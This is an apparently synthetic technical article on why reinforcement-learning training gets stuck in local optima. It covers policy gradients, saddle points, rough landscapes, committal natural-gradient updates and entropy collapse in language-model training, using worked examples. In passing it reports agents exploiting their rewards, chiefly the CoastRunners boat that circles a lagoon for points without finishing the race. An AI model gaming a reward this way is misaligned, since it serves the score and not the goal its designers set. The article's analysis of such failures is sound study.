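# Local optima in reinforcement learning, and how rich environments, self-play and retraining change the strategies found

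## How a policy is trained

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour a little at a time to collect more of them. Because each change starts from the program's current behaviour, training can get stuck at a local optimum, which is roughly a strategy that works and that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

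The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test of new algorithms. It is flat and can move only forwards or backwards in a vertical plane. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) described a training run in which researchers rewarded the robot for its velocity, hoping it would learn an ordinary running gait. Instead, it flipped onto its back and learned to move along that way.

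Irpan explains this as a series of improvements. During early random movements, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so training turned it into a habit. A single large burst of force while falling then produced a backflip, which earned slightly more, so the backflip became a habit too. By then the robot was consistently landing on its back, and Irpan guessed that moving forward from that position was easier to learn than getting up and running.

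He offered this as his "best guess" about one video and did not test it, for example by retraining from a point before the backflip. The rules of the simulation are consistent with his explanation, though. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reference page for the current version, the reward is forward velocity minus a small penalty for large torques, and an episode always runs for 1,000 timesteps. There is therefore no separate penalty for toppling over, and a robot on its back can use the rest of the episode to earn reward.

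### States, actions and returns

At each timestep, the learning program (the agent) receives a description of its situation (the state) and responds with an action. For the half-cheetah, the state is 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the body, the angles of the joints, and the speeds at which all of these change. The action is six torques, one for each joint the agent controls. Because the state includes the tilt, the agent has the information that it is upside down, but the reward does not depend on the tilt.

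An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Here it covers 50 simulated seconds and begins from a slightly randomised pose. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the letter θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights, or parameters. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

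G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner. Returns vary between episodes because the starting pose, the policy's choices and sometimes the environment are random. The expected return, J(θ), is the average over this randomness, and the aim of training is to find parameters θ that maximize it.

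A return is a single number that does not record how the agent earned it. When a simulated humanoid is trained to walk, the standard reward includes 5 points for every timestep in which it has not fallen. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that a humanoid standing still for 1,000 steps therefore collects nearly 5,000 points, well above the 2,500 that one earlier group had used as the threshold for success. The search method did find policies that stood still for the whole episode, which the paper describes as "likely local optima". To address this, the researchers subtracted the bonus during training.

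### The policy gradient

The most direct way to increase J(θ) is to work out which small change in the parameters would raise it fastest and then make that change. This direction is the policy gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give several equivalent expressions for it, of which the most useful is:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

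Here π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at time t, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more probable. The advantage A is the expected return after taking this action and then following the policy, minus the expected return from the same state when the policy chooses the action as usual. The update raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The sum runs over the timesteps of an episode, and E is the average over episodes.

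Suppose that in some state a policy lunges half the time and stands still half the time, and that the average return is 3 after lunging and 1 after standing still. The overall average is 2, so lunging has an advantage of +1 and standing still has an advantage of −1, and the update moves probability from standing still to lunging. Suppose the policy can also take a proper stride, which would lead to a return of 10, but it does so only once in a million times. Striding has a large advantage but contributes very little to the average, because the average weights each action by how often the policy takes it. A sample of a few thousand episodes will probably not contain a stride at all.

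Nobody can compute the average exactly, so it is estimated during training. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, describes the basic loop: run the current policy for a batch of episodes, compute the gradient from the results, take one small step in that direction, then repeat with the updated policy. The estimate is noisy because the effect of any one action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. Usually, a second network is added to predict the return from each state, so that the advantage measures only how far the actual return differs from the prediction. This reduces the noise but introduces systematic error if the predictions are wrong. Schulman and colleagues considered this error worse than the noise, because it can lead training to a poor solution that is "not even a local optimum", however much data there is.

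The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that policy gradient methods have been proven to converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. Even in these cases, the theory does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

### Where the data come from

In reinforcement learning, the distribution of the training data depends on the parameters that training is adjusting. OpenAI lists this as the first difference from ordinary supervised training. A program that learns to classify photographs, for example, works from a fixed collection that its mistakes do not change. In reinforcement learning, Irpan writes, "Your data comes from your current policy." If a half-cheetah flips over at the start of every episode, it gets thousands of timesteps of experience on its back and almost none upright, so its estimates improve for moving on its back and stay poor for running upright.

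Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best, in order to find out what they lead to. A policy that assigns probabilities to actions explores to some extent by itself. The simplest deliberate scheme, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the less favoured action comes up 5% of the time. That is often enough if a single unusual action can reveal something better, but five unusual actions in a row come up about once in three million attempts. Other schemes deviate more consistently, for example by repeating each random choice for several steps. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (2020) describes a scheme that adds noise to the policy's weights at the start of an episode and acts with the altered copy throughout, because the paper's algorithms could otherwise converge to local optima. However,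 an agent that explores too much gathers mostly useless data.

Value-based methods depend less on data from the current policy. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, they define the policy only implicitly, through a value function. The network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This target is valid whichever policy produced the step, so the agent can store old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, whereas the basic policy gradient needs a fresh batch for every update. But the buffer holds only what earlier versions of the agent did, and value-based methods can also get stuck in local optima. Irpan's half-cheetah, which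 ended up on its back, was trained with Normalized Advantage Functions, a value-based method for continuous actions.

Chance also strongly affects the result of training. A random seed is an integer that fixes the output of a program's random number generators, which determine the network's initial weights, the starting poses and the exploratory actions. Runs that differ only in their seeds diverge because slightly different early experience leads to different policies, which then collect different data. Irpan trained an agent with ten different seeds on one of the easiest tasks, balancing a pendulum, and three of the ten runs failed. In another of his examples, a simulated arm began with random weights that happened to command nearly maximal force at every joint. It spun at full speed and never learned to stop, because stopping would have taken several exploratory steps in a row.

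In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the half-cheetah ten times with one policy gradient algorithm and identical settings apart from the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed enough for a statistical test to treat them as coming from different distributions (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be halved in 126 ways, so the p-value deserves less weight than the visible gap between the curves, which could be mistaken for a difference between two algorithms. Selective reporting can exploit this variation. When *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried to reproduce a well-known set of results, keeping only the best 5 of 30 seeds brought the numbers closer to the published ones. The paper condemns this practice, which it used for the sake of the reproduction.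 A single stuck run, such as the half-cheetah's, therefore shows that an outcome is possible but not how often it occurs.

Language models fit the same scheme. The text so far is the state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a response is a sequence of actions. A program that checks the answer, or a reward model trained on people's preferences, scores the response. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) extends the standard notation to both kinds of reward.

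### The landscape

Researchers often picture training as a search on a landscape, where each setting of the parameters θ is a location and the expected return J(θ) is the height there. Training moves uphill using only the local slope, so it may stop at a local optimum, a peak lower than another elsewhere on the landscape.

Some algorithms fit this picture almost literally. The method in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* makes a small random change to the weights, runs the policy once with the change and once with its opposite, and moves the weights towards whichever earned more reward, averaging over many such pairs. As the simulated humanoid improved, the same small changes to its weights produced larger and larger swings in reward, because a slightly altered walker may fall early and lose most of its return. Without a correction for this, the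 steps at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than those at the start.

Researchers can draw the whole surface for a very small policy, as *Parameter-Based Value Functions* does for a one-dimensional control problem where the policy is a straight line with a slope and an offset. For larger policies, they draw slices. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) picked two random directions in the space of a network's weights, laid a grid over the plane they span, ran the policy for 10 episodes at each grid point and plotted the average return. Researchers can also measure how wide a hill is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) altered trained policies by larger and larger random amounts until half of 64 altered copies could no longer do the task. Evolution strategies, a method related to random search, found wider hills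 than PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. The hills were 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide, depending on how the paper defined failure.

The main weakness of the landscape image is that it has only two horizontal dimensions, while the real space has one for each weight in the network. Even the smallest network that connects the half-cheetah's sensors to its joints has 108 weights, by the count in *Data-efficient Neuroevolution with Kernel-Based Surrogate Models* (2018). The default policy network of Henderson and colleagues, with two layers of 64 units, has about 5,700 on the same robot, and their largest has about 129,000. Many later networks have millions, and large language models have billions. A drawing of two random directions leaves out nearly all of the space, so a point that looks like a summit may lie on a slope that rises in a direction not shown. Training can miss that direction too,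 because it may be one among millions and a noisy sample of episodes may give no sign of it.

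## What a local optimum is and what only resembles one

A policy with parameters θ is a local optimum if no sufficiently small change to θ raises the expected return J(θ), but a better policy exists elsewhere. In symbols, there is some ε > 0 such that J(θ′) ≤ J(θ) for every θ′ within distance ε of θ, while some θ* has J(θ*) > J(θ). The global optimum is the best policy that the parameters can express. Mathematicians usually count it as a local optimum too, but here the term excludes it. The basin of a solution is the set of starting points from which training ends at that solution.

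Training can also stall in places that are not local optima. A stationary point is any setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero, which includes minima of the return as well as maxima. A saddle point is a stationary point where the return rises in some directions and falls in others, so a small change to the parameters can still improve it. On a plateau, improvement is also possible, but the gradient is too small or too noisy for visible progress. Local optima, saddle points and plateaus can all produce the same flat learning curve.

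Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, argue that the literature misuses the term "locally optimal". Without further assumptions, a method that uses only gradients is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, which may be a saddle point. Some earlier papers claimed that training converges to a local optimum from any starting point, but their arguments supported this only for training that starts near one. Zhang and colleagues proved that periodically enlarging the step size moves training away from saddle points if the rewards are all positive or all negative and certain other conditions hold. When they shifted the rewards of a pendulum-balancing task to meet the condition on rewards, training ended at better policies.

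### A two-step task

Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice. Choosing A both times pays 1, choosing B both times pays 2, and one of each pays 0. If a single probability p of choosing A governs both steps, the expected return is

J(p) = p² + 2(1 − p)²

The slope is 6p − 4, which is zero at p = 2/3. The return there is also 2/3, the lowest value on the curve. Training that starts at p = 0.6 moves down to p = 0 and a return of 2. A start at p = 0.7, or anywhere else above 2/3, is in the basin of the worse solution. Training from there moves up to p = 1 and stops at a return of 1, because an agent that mostly chooses A will usually pair an occasional B with an A and earn nothing.

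Whether a search gets stuck at "always A" depends on its step size and on the objective. As p falls from 1, the return drops and does not get back to 1 until p = 1/3. A search that changes p by at most 0.6 therefore finds nothing better, but a change of 0.7 is large enough to reach a higher return. If the reward for a mixture were 1.5 instead of 0, J(p) would simplify to 2 − p, and training would reach "always B" from any starting point.

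The policy class, meaning the set of policies that the parameters can express, also matters. If the agent chooses A with probability x at the first step and y at the second, the return becomes xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y). "Always A" is still a local optimum, but the point x = y = 2/3 is a saddle. Raising both probabilities or lowering both improves the return, while raising one and lowering the other reduces it. With a single p, the two probabilities could only change together, so the same policy was a minimum.

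Now let the second choice depend on the first. The agent begins with A with probability p. It then chooses A with probability q if its first choice was A, and with probability r if its first choice was B:

J = pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − r)

These three numbers can express every possible policy for the task, yet "always A" (p = q = r = 1) is still a local optimum. When p = 1, the agent never visits the state after B, so r has no effect on the return and the gradient with respect to r, −2(1 − p), is zero. Choosing B first more often lowers the return as long as r is above 1/2. With r near 1, for example, the agent would almost always follow B with A and earn 0.

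Training can end up there without starting at p = 1. If all three probabilities start at 0.9, the gradient pushes p up at a rate of 0.7 and r down at a rate of only 0.2. By the time p reaches 1, r has fallen to about 0.89, where it stays.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the episodes start in the state after B. The gradient then favours lowering r, with a magnitude of at least 0.2 whatever the value of p. The agent learns to follow B with B, and once r drops below 1/2, choosing B first gives a higher return than choosing A. This removes the local optimum without changing the rewards, the policy class or the learning rule.

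### When every stationary point is a global optimum

Bhandari and Russo (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*. They open with an example much like the single-p version of the task. An agent incurs a cost of 1 per period for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for moving between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost is 10 for always staying left and 2 for moving right and staying there. But if the same probability of choosing "right" applies in both places, raising it slightly from zero makes the agent occasionally cross over and come straight back, at a cost of 2 each way, so gradient descent on the cost settles on "always left".

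Their theorem rules out such traps under three main conditions. First, the algorithm has the exact gradient. Second, episodes start often enough in every part of the state space that an optimal policy visits. Third, the policy class is closed under policy improvement, which means that improving a policy in the class always gives another policy in the class. A policy improvement step picks, in each state, the action that is best if the current policy takes over afterwards. (There are also technical requirements, mainly that this one-step problem has no bad stationary points of its own.) Under these conditions every stationary point is a global optimum, even though the objective is not concave.

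The proof uses the fact that the policy gradient for the long problem equals the gradient of the one-step problem, averaged over the states that the policy visits. If this gradient is zero, no policy in the class offers a one-step improvement, and closure then means that no policy outside the class does either. Since episodes start in all the states that matter, this holds in each of them. By a standard result in dynamic programming, a policy with no one-step improvement in any state is optimal.

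A class of policies can contain the best policy and still not be closed. The class with a single p contains "always B", the best way to play the two-step task, but it still has a trap. When p is near 1, the improvement step keeps A at the start and after A but switches to B after B, and a single p cannot express that combination. A table with a separate probability for every action in every state is closed. So are linear controllers for linear systems with quadratic costs, and threshold rules for deciding when to accept an offer.

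For tasks with a fixed number of steps and separate parameters for each step, Bhandari and Russo need weaker assumptions. The policy class only has to contain a policy that acts optimally from every state, provided that episodes can begin at the later steps. They argue backwards from the last step, just as the two-step agent learned to follow B with B before it learned to begin with B.

Deep reinforcement learning usually violates all three conditions. Poor coverage is probably the most damaging violation. Half-cheetah episodes, for example, all begin from nearly the same pose. In an appendix, Bhandari and Russo use a chain of states to show that narrow starting conditions can create true local optima. They read earlier work as having clearly established only that gradients can become very small. A simulator can often restart the agent in an arbitrary state, but someone training a physical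 robot has much less freedom to choose where it starts.

Neural networks complicate the condition on the policy class because they share weights between states, much as the single p is shared between steps. Bhandari and Russo expect large networks to be approximately closed and prove a bound for that case. If the best one-step improvement within the class falls short of the true one by at most ε, the average reward per step at a stationary point is below the optimum by at most κε/(1 − γ), where κ measures how badly the starting states cover those that the optimal policy visits. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 10, the bound is 1,000ε, so it can permit a large loss from a small shortfall, though the actual loss may be far smaller. The bound also assumes that the one-step problem has no bad stationary points, and whether that holds for complex networks is an open research question.

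Inexact gradients look like the least serious violation. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) measured how well the gradients that PPO computes from its default 64 samples agree with an estimate from 10 million. On Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target, the configurations that learned better had less accurate gradients. They suggest that noise can help training leave shallow local optima, but also that gradients become harder to estimate near a good solution, so it is unclear whether the inaccuracy helped learning or resulted from it. In theory, too, noise often doesn't change where training ends if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

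### Convergence that takes too long

Policies that choose among a fixed set of actions usually use a softmax, in which the network gives each action a score z and the action's probability is proportional to e^z. No probability can be exactly zero, so a policy that always picks the best action exists only in the limit of infinite scores. Bhandari and Russo point out that their theorem is not useful here, because the landscape normally has no stationary points. They restore the guarantee by penalising near-deterministic policies, an idea related to the entropy bonuses common in practice.

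In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) credit other researchers with remarkable progress towards proving that softmax policy gradients find near-optimal policies in problems with finitely many states and actions. Their own result is about how long this can take.

The softmax gradient for an action's score shrinks as the action's probability falls. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 2, and can adjust only B's score. If B starts with a probability of one in a million, exact gradient steps of size 1 need about a million updates to make it as likely as A. Each update increases the expected reward, so the agent is on a plateau rather than at a local optimum.

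Over many steps, the delays can compound. Li and colleagues proved that the number of updates can reach

(1/η) · |S|^(2^Ω(1/(1 − γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and Ω hides a constant factor. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, or 100 when γ = 0.99, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent. The result holds even with exact gradients, a favourable initial policy and starting states that make exploration easy. It describes a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be far quicker. Even so, it shows that a proof of convergence to the global optimum can coexist with training that never gets there in any practical amount of time.

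### What measured landscapes look like

In these small examples the return changes smoothly with the parameters, but in measurements on simulated robots it often does not. In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) took a trained policy for a simulated humanoid, changed one weight of its network by amounts between −1 and 1, and evaluated each variant over 1,000 timesteps. The resulting curve was jagged and had sudden jumps, partly because an episode ends when the humanoid falls.

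Their simulator can trace how each weight affects every later state, so it yields a gradient directly. The size of that gradient exceeded 10⁶. A gradient that large is accurate only over a tiny distance, so following it helps little. Their method instead cuts the episode into windows of 32 steps and uses a second network to estimate the reward after each window. The resulting landscape is much smoother but only approximates the true one.

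*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) explains how a landscape can be so rough that it has no gradient. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical runs move apart roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards as γ^t. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the difference between the runs grows faster than discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.99, this happens when the gap grows by more than about 1% per step.

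In that case the theory guarantees only that a change of size d in the parameters alters the return by at most a constant times d^α, where α = −ln γ/λ is below 1. Wang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upright. At that value, a parameter change 100 times smaller makes the change in return only about 7 times smaller, so the measured slope keeps growing without converging as the parameter change shrinks. In the same test, the return for an ordinary pendulum was smooth. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 and jagged at γ = 0.99.

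The formal result is narrower than the plots suggest. It puts an upper limit on how rough the landscape can be but doesn't prove that any given task is that rough, and it applies only to deterministic policies in tasks that never end. Wang and colleagues note that the return is provably smooth if the episode is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. A gradient then exists but can still be useless, as with the humanoid. Their experiments also used randomly drawn weights rather than trained policies.

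*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) attributes the success of policy gradients on these rough landscapes to the policy's own randomness. When a policy adds random noise to its actions, its expected return is an average over many nearby actions, which smooths out the small bumps. The smoothed landscape has a usable gradient, but that gradient is for the smoothed objective rather than the original one.

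Suppose the action is a steering angle, and a band of angles 0.01 wide gives a reward of 10 while a broad range elsewhere gives 1. A policy aimed at the centre of the narrow band, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, hits it about 0.8% of the time, so the band adds only 0.08 to the expected return. With noise of 0.001, the same policy would have an expected return of nearly 10. The larger noise removes the better solution from the landscape of expected return that training climbs. In the 2024 experiments, a hopper learning to stand failed both when the noise was too small and when it was too large. The paper gives the same explanation for why policy gradients struggle to control quadrotor drones, a task in which good policies occupy a narrow spike in the landscape.

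The roughness of the surface does not reliably predict how well training goes. Schneider and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices for PPO, using 200,000 samples at each of 961 grid points. On Reacher, commanding joint torques gave a rugged surface with many local optima, and the policy learned poorly. Commanding joint positions or velocities gave a simpler surface. For a simulated walker, torque control and another way of commanding the joints gave surfaces that looked almost the same, yet the policy learned significantly better with torque control. They also plotted the return and the surrogate loss, which PPO optimises on each batch of data in place of the return. The two surfaces differed strikingly, so a peak of one need not be a peak of the other.

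### Failures that are not local optima

When training ends in a disappointing policy, a useful test is to calculate the return that the researchers' preferred solution would earn under the reward they actually used. The disappointing policy can be a local optimum only if that return is higher than its own. The standing humanoid meets this condition because a humanoid that walked for the whole episode would collect the same bonus for staying up and more reward for moving forward.

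The preferred solution may score exactly the same as the one training found. This is common when a program marks a language model's answers as right or wrong, so a clumsy proof and an elegant one both earn 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that all policies that are always correct have the same expected reward. A model that repeats one correct answer scores the same as one that spreads its probability over many. Unlike on a plateau, there is no higher reward to find, so neither better exploration nor a fresh start would make the reward favor the elegant proof.

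Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model (the model before this training), which breaks the tie. In Dymetman's toy example, the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and gives the remaining 0.50 to wrong ones. As the penalty weakens, the ideal policy approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, the same proportions with the wrong answers removed. The penalty therefore favours the correct answers the base model already tended to write, even if they are clumsy.

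The tie-break can also fail when the network cannot match that ideal exactly. Dymetman compares a policy that stays close to the ideal proportions and is correct 93% of the time with one that is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. If the penalty is weak enough, the second scores higher on the training objective. To favour elegance, the developers would have to put it into the reward, for example by penalising length.

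The solution the designers wanted may also score lower than the one the agent found, in which case the reward is at fault. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, and it scored more than human players without completing the race. There may have been a higher-scoring loop, so the agent could have been at a local optimum of the points score. But because finishing the race scored less than circling, the researchers would have had to change the reward, not search more thoroughly, to get the agent to finish.

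Finally, the preferred solution may score higher but lie outside the policy class. In a modified version of the two-step task, A followed by B gives a return of 2, A twice gives 1, and anything else gives 0. If the agent must choose A with the same probability p at both steps, its expected return is J(p) = p² + 2p(1 − p) = 2p − p², which rises until p = 1. "Always A", with a return of 1, is the global optimum of this class, and training reaches it from every starting point. The agent can achieve an expected return of 2 only if it can tell the first step from the second. A real agent has the same limitation when the right action depends on something it saw earlier and its network has no memory.

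Researchers can check for this by training the same network to imitate the better behaviour. If the copy earns the higher return, the policy class is adequate, and the problem is either how reinforcement learning searched it or a network that has lost its ability to learn. If the copy fails, the result is harder to interpret, because imitation training can also get stuck.

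## How early success narrows the search

An untrained policy acts roughly at random, so the first workable action it finds is usually easy to find by chance. Training makes that action more likely. The next batch of episodes then contains more of it and less of everything else, so its estimated value becomes accurate while better actions stay rare or untried. The next update uses that batch and makes the same action more likely again. In Irpan's account, this is how the half-cheetah went from falling forward to moving on its back.

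The strategy an agent learns depends on how easy each action is to discover as well as on its reward. The policy gradient raises an action's score at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions. It picks a useless action, with reward 0, 89.9% of the time, A, with reward 1, 10% of the time, and B, with reward 2, 0.1% of the time. The average reward is about 0.1, so A's advantage is about 0.9 and B's is about 1.9. But A's score rises 47 times as fast as B's because the agent tries A 100 times as often.

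A's success then limits B's growth. As A becomes more likely, the average reward climbs towards 1, which cuts B's advantage from 1.9 to 1. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so A's fast-rising score pushes B's probability down even while B's own score is rising. If the scores follow the exact gradient in small steps, B's probability grows a little as the useless action becomes less likely, then falls to about one in 3,000 by the time A's probability reaches 99%. A better strategy that needs a long run of unusual actions would start from a far smaller probability.

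### A choice between two actions

Once the useless action has gone, the agent chooses between A and B. If it picks B with probability q, its expected reward is 1 + q, and the gradient with respect to B's score is

q × (2 − (1 + q)) = q(1 − q)

This equals 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.0099 at q = 0.01, so the gradient towards B, the better action, is about 25 times smaller when the agent rarely takes it. As in the earlier one-in-a-million example, this is a plateau, so an agent with exact gradients would eventually learn to choose B.

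Real training estimates the gradient from samples. At q = 0.001, a batch of 64 choices contains no B about 94% of the time (0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.94). The effect of such a batch depends on the baseline, which is the amount training subtracts from each reward. If the baseline is the batch's own average, every advantage (reward minus baseline) is zero and the policy does not change. If there is no baseline, all 64 rewards of 1 push A's probability up further. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can help if q was still large enough then for most batches to include B.

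### Why sampled updates can commit to the worse action

Some algorithms are much more prone to this than others. The natural policy gradient rescales the update to compensate for the small gradient when the policy is nearly certain. In the two-action choice, it divides the gradient by q(1 − q), so the update towards B is the same size at every q. With exact gradients, a starting q of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the ordinary gradient takes about 1,100 updates to make B as likely as A, and the natural gradient takes 46.

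With one sampled action per update and no baseline, the ranking reverses. Each time the agent draws A, the ordinary gradient lowers B's score by the step size times q, which is tiny when q is small. The natural gradient lowers it by the step size divided by 1 − q, or about 0.1 each time. The average update still favours B under both methods, because a rare draw of B produces a large move towards B, but the agent has to make that draw first. Under the ordinary gradient, the chance of 1,000 draws without a single B is about one in a thousand. Under the natural gradient, each draw of A cuts the odds of B by roughly a tenth, so q shrinks geometrically, and the chance that the agent never draws B again is about 90%.

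Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this behaviour committal and describe a vicious cycle in which bad updates lead to worse policies, which lead to worse updates. They ran the natural gradient on a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which gives the same updates as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5% settled on the worse action at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

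The problem extends beyond two actions. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of converging on any action, however bad. The same holds for a method that divides each gradient by its length. The ordinary softmax gradient is slower when gradients are exact, but its sampled version converges to the best action in probability, so the chance of a sizeable shortfall tends to zero.

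Mei and colleagues use a quantity called the committal rate to explain why some algorithms keep trying other actions while others may stop. It measures how fast the probability of all other actions shrinks if the agent keeps drawing the same one. If that probability shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of updates, the chances of drawing something else add up to infinity, so the agent will eventually try another action. If it shrinks geometrically, they add up to a finite number and the agent may never do so. Mei and colleagues proved that this forces a trade-off for any algorithm without outside information about which action is best. It can either reach the best action with certainty at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster with some risk of never reaching it. They use the result to explain why practical methods are so sensitive to random initialisation.

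Mei and colleagues analyze a single decision with noise-free rewards, so their results do not show how often a large network fails this way. PPO is often interpreted as an approximation of the natural gradient, yet they note its outstanding results on hard tasks such as manipulating objects with a robotic hand.

The choice of baseline may account for part of that gap. Chung and colleagues tested the natural gradient on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action 0.6% of the time. They set the baseline either half a unit above or half a unit below the value that minimises noise, so the updates were equally noisy in both cases. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline ended on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 with the higher one reached the best action. All 15 runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline, which is the most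 common choice in practice, also reached the best action.

The two-action example shows why the average works as a baseline. If the baseline is 1 + q, drawing A gives an advantage of −q, so even a draw of A raises the probability of B. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that a baseline of this kind is enough for the sampled natural gradient to converge to the best policy. But this protection depends on the baseline being accurate. A network that learns to predict the reward from batches containing only A will predict 1, and then drawing A doesn't change either action's probability. As another remedy, Chung and colleagues propose collecting the data with a separate policy that keeps every action's probability above some minimum.

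### Policy entropy and the entropy bonus

Researchers track this narrowing with policy entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

For two actions, H is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.056 at q = 0.01 and zero when the agent is certain. An entropy bonus adds τH to the reward, where τ sets its strength. In the two-action example, the gradient becomes

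q(1 − q) × [1 + τ log((1 − q)/q)]

With τ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, this is 0.0144 instead of 0.0099. The benefit can be larger than this difference, because the entropy can be computed directly from the policy's probabilities, so the bonus raises B's score even when the batch contains no B.

But the bonus favours every rare action, including useless ones, and it changes which policy is best. With τ = 1, the total is highest at q = 0.73, where the agent still takes the worse action more than a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore often reduce τ during training.

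In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, an early study from 2019, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues examined how an entropy bonus changes the optimization landscape. They placed an agent in the corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a smaller reward at one corner and a larger one at another. About 25% of randomly initialized policies ended up at the smaller reward. Sampling noise could not have caused this, because the gradient was computed exactly. Adding a bonus that faded during training reduced the share to zero. Around the worse solution, none of the random directions they tried improved the return, but many did once they added the bonus.

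They then varied the noise in the actions of simulated robots, which for this type of policy is equivalent to varying the entropy. On the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, noisier policies learned faster and reached final rewards 2 to 8 times those of policies trained with a standard deviation of 0.1. In some cases, when the policy was noisy, reward rose steadily along a straight line through parameter space from a poor solution to a good one. On the half-cheetah, though, all noise levels ended at similar rewards, extra noise hardly changed the landscape, and they found no such paths. The experiments used linear policies with a few hundred parameters and five seeds per setting. Even so, the contrast between such similar robots is a reason not to expect extra entropy to help as much on every task.

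### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model has an entropy at every token, and researchers usually report the average. When reinforcement learning trains a model to solve maths problems, this average often drops quickly while accuracy rises, and then both level off. The pattern is known as entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted it with a simple equation:

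R = −a·e^H + b

R is performance on validation problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. On this reading, the model trades entropy for accuracy and stops improving when no entropy is left. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that slow the fall in entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that contribute most to it.

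Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether raising entropy is enough to raise the plateau. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in three runs. The baseline used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The other two runs added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, one in the training loss and one in the reward, both with a weight of 0.01. All three runs then continued for another 500 steps with plain GRPO.

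Both bonuses raised entropy while they were active. After step 500, the runs drifted back towards the baseline, and neither reached a higher plateau. Jia and colleagues describe an early lag, but it is unclear from their description whether one or both runs started the second half behind the baseline.

This is evidence against the idea that a period of extra exploration early on leads to a better solution later. It is weaker evidence against Cui and colleagues' equation, which would also predict the same final accuracy if entropy fell back to the baseline's level once the bonus stopped. The experiment had one run per condition and one bonus strength, and did not test a bonus that stayed on throughout. Jia and colleagues say their result does not rule out a causal role for entropy in other interventions.

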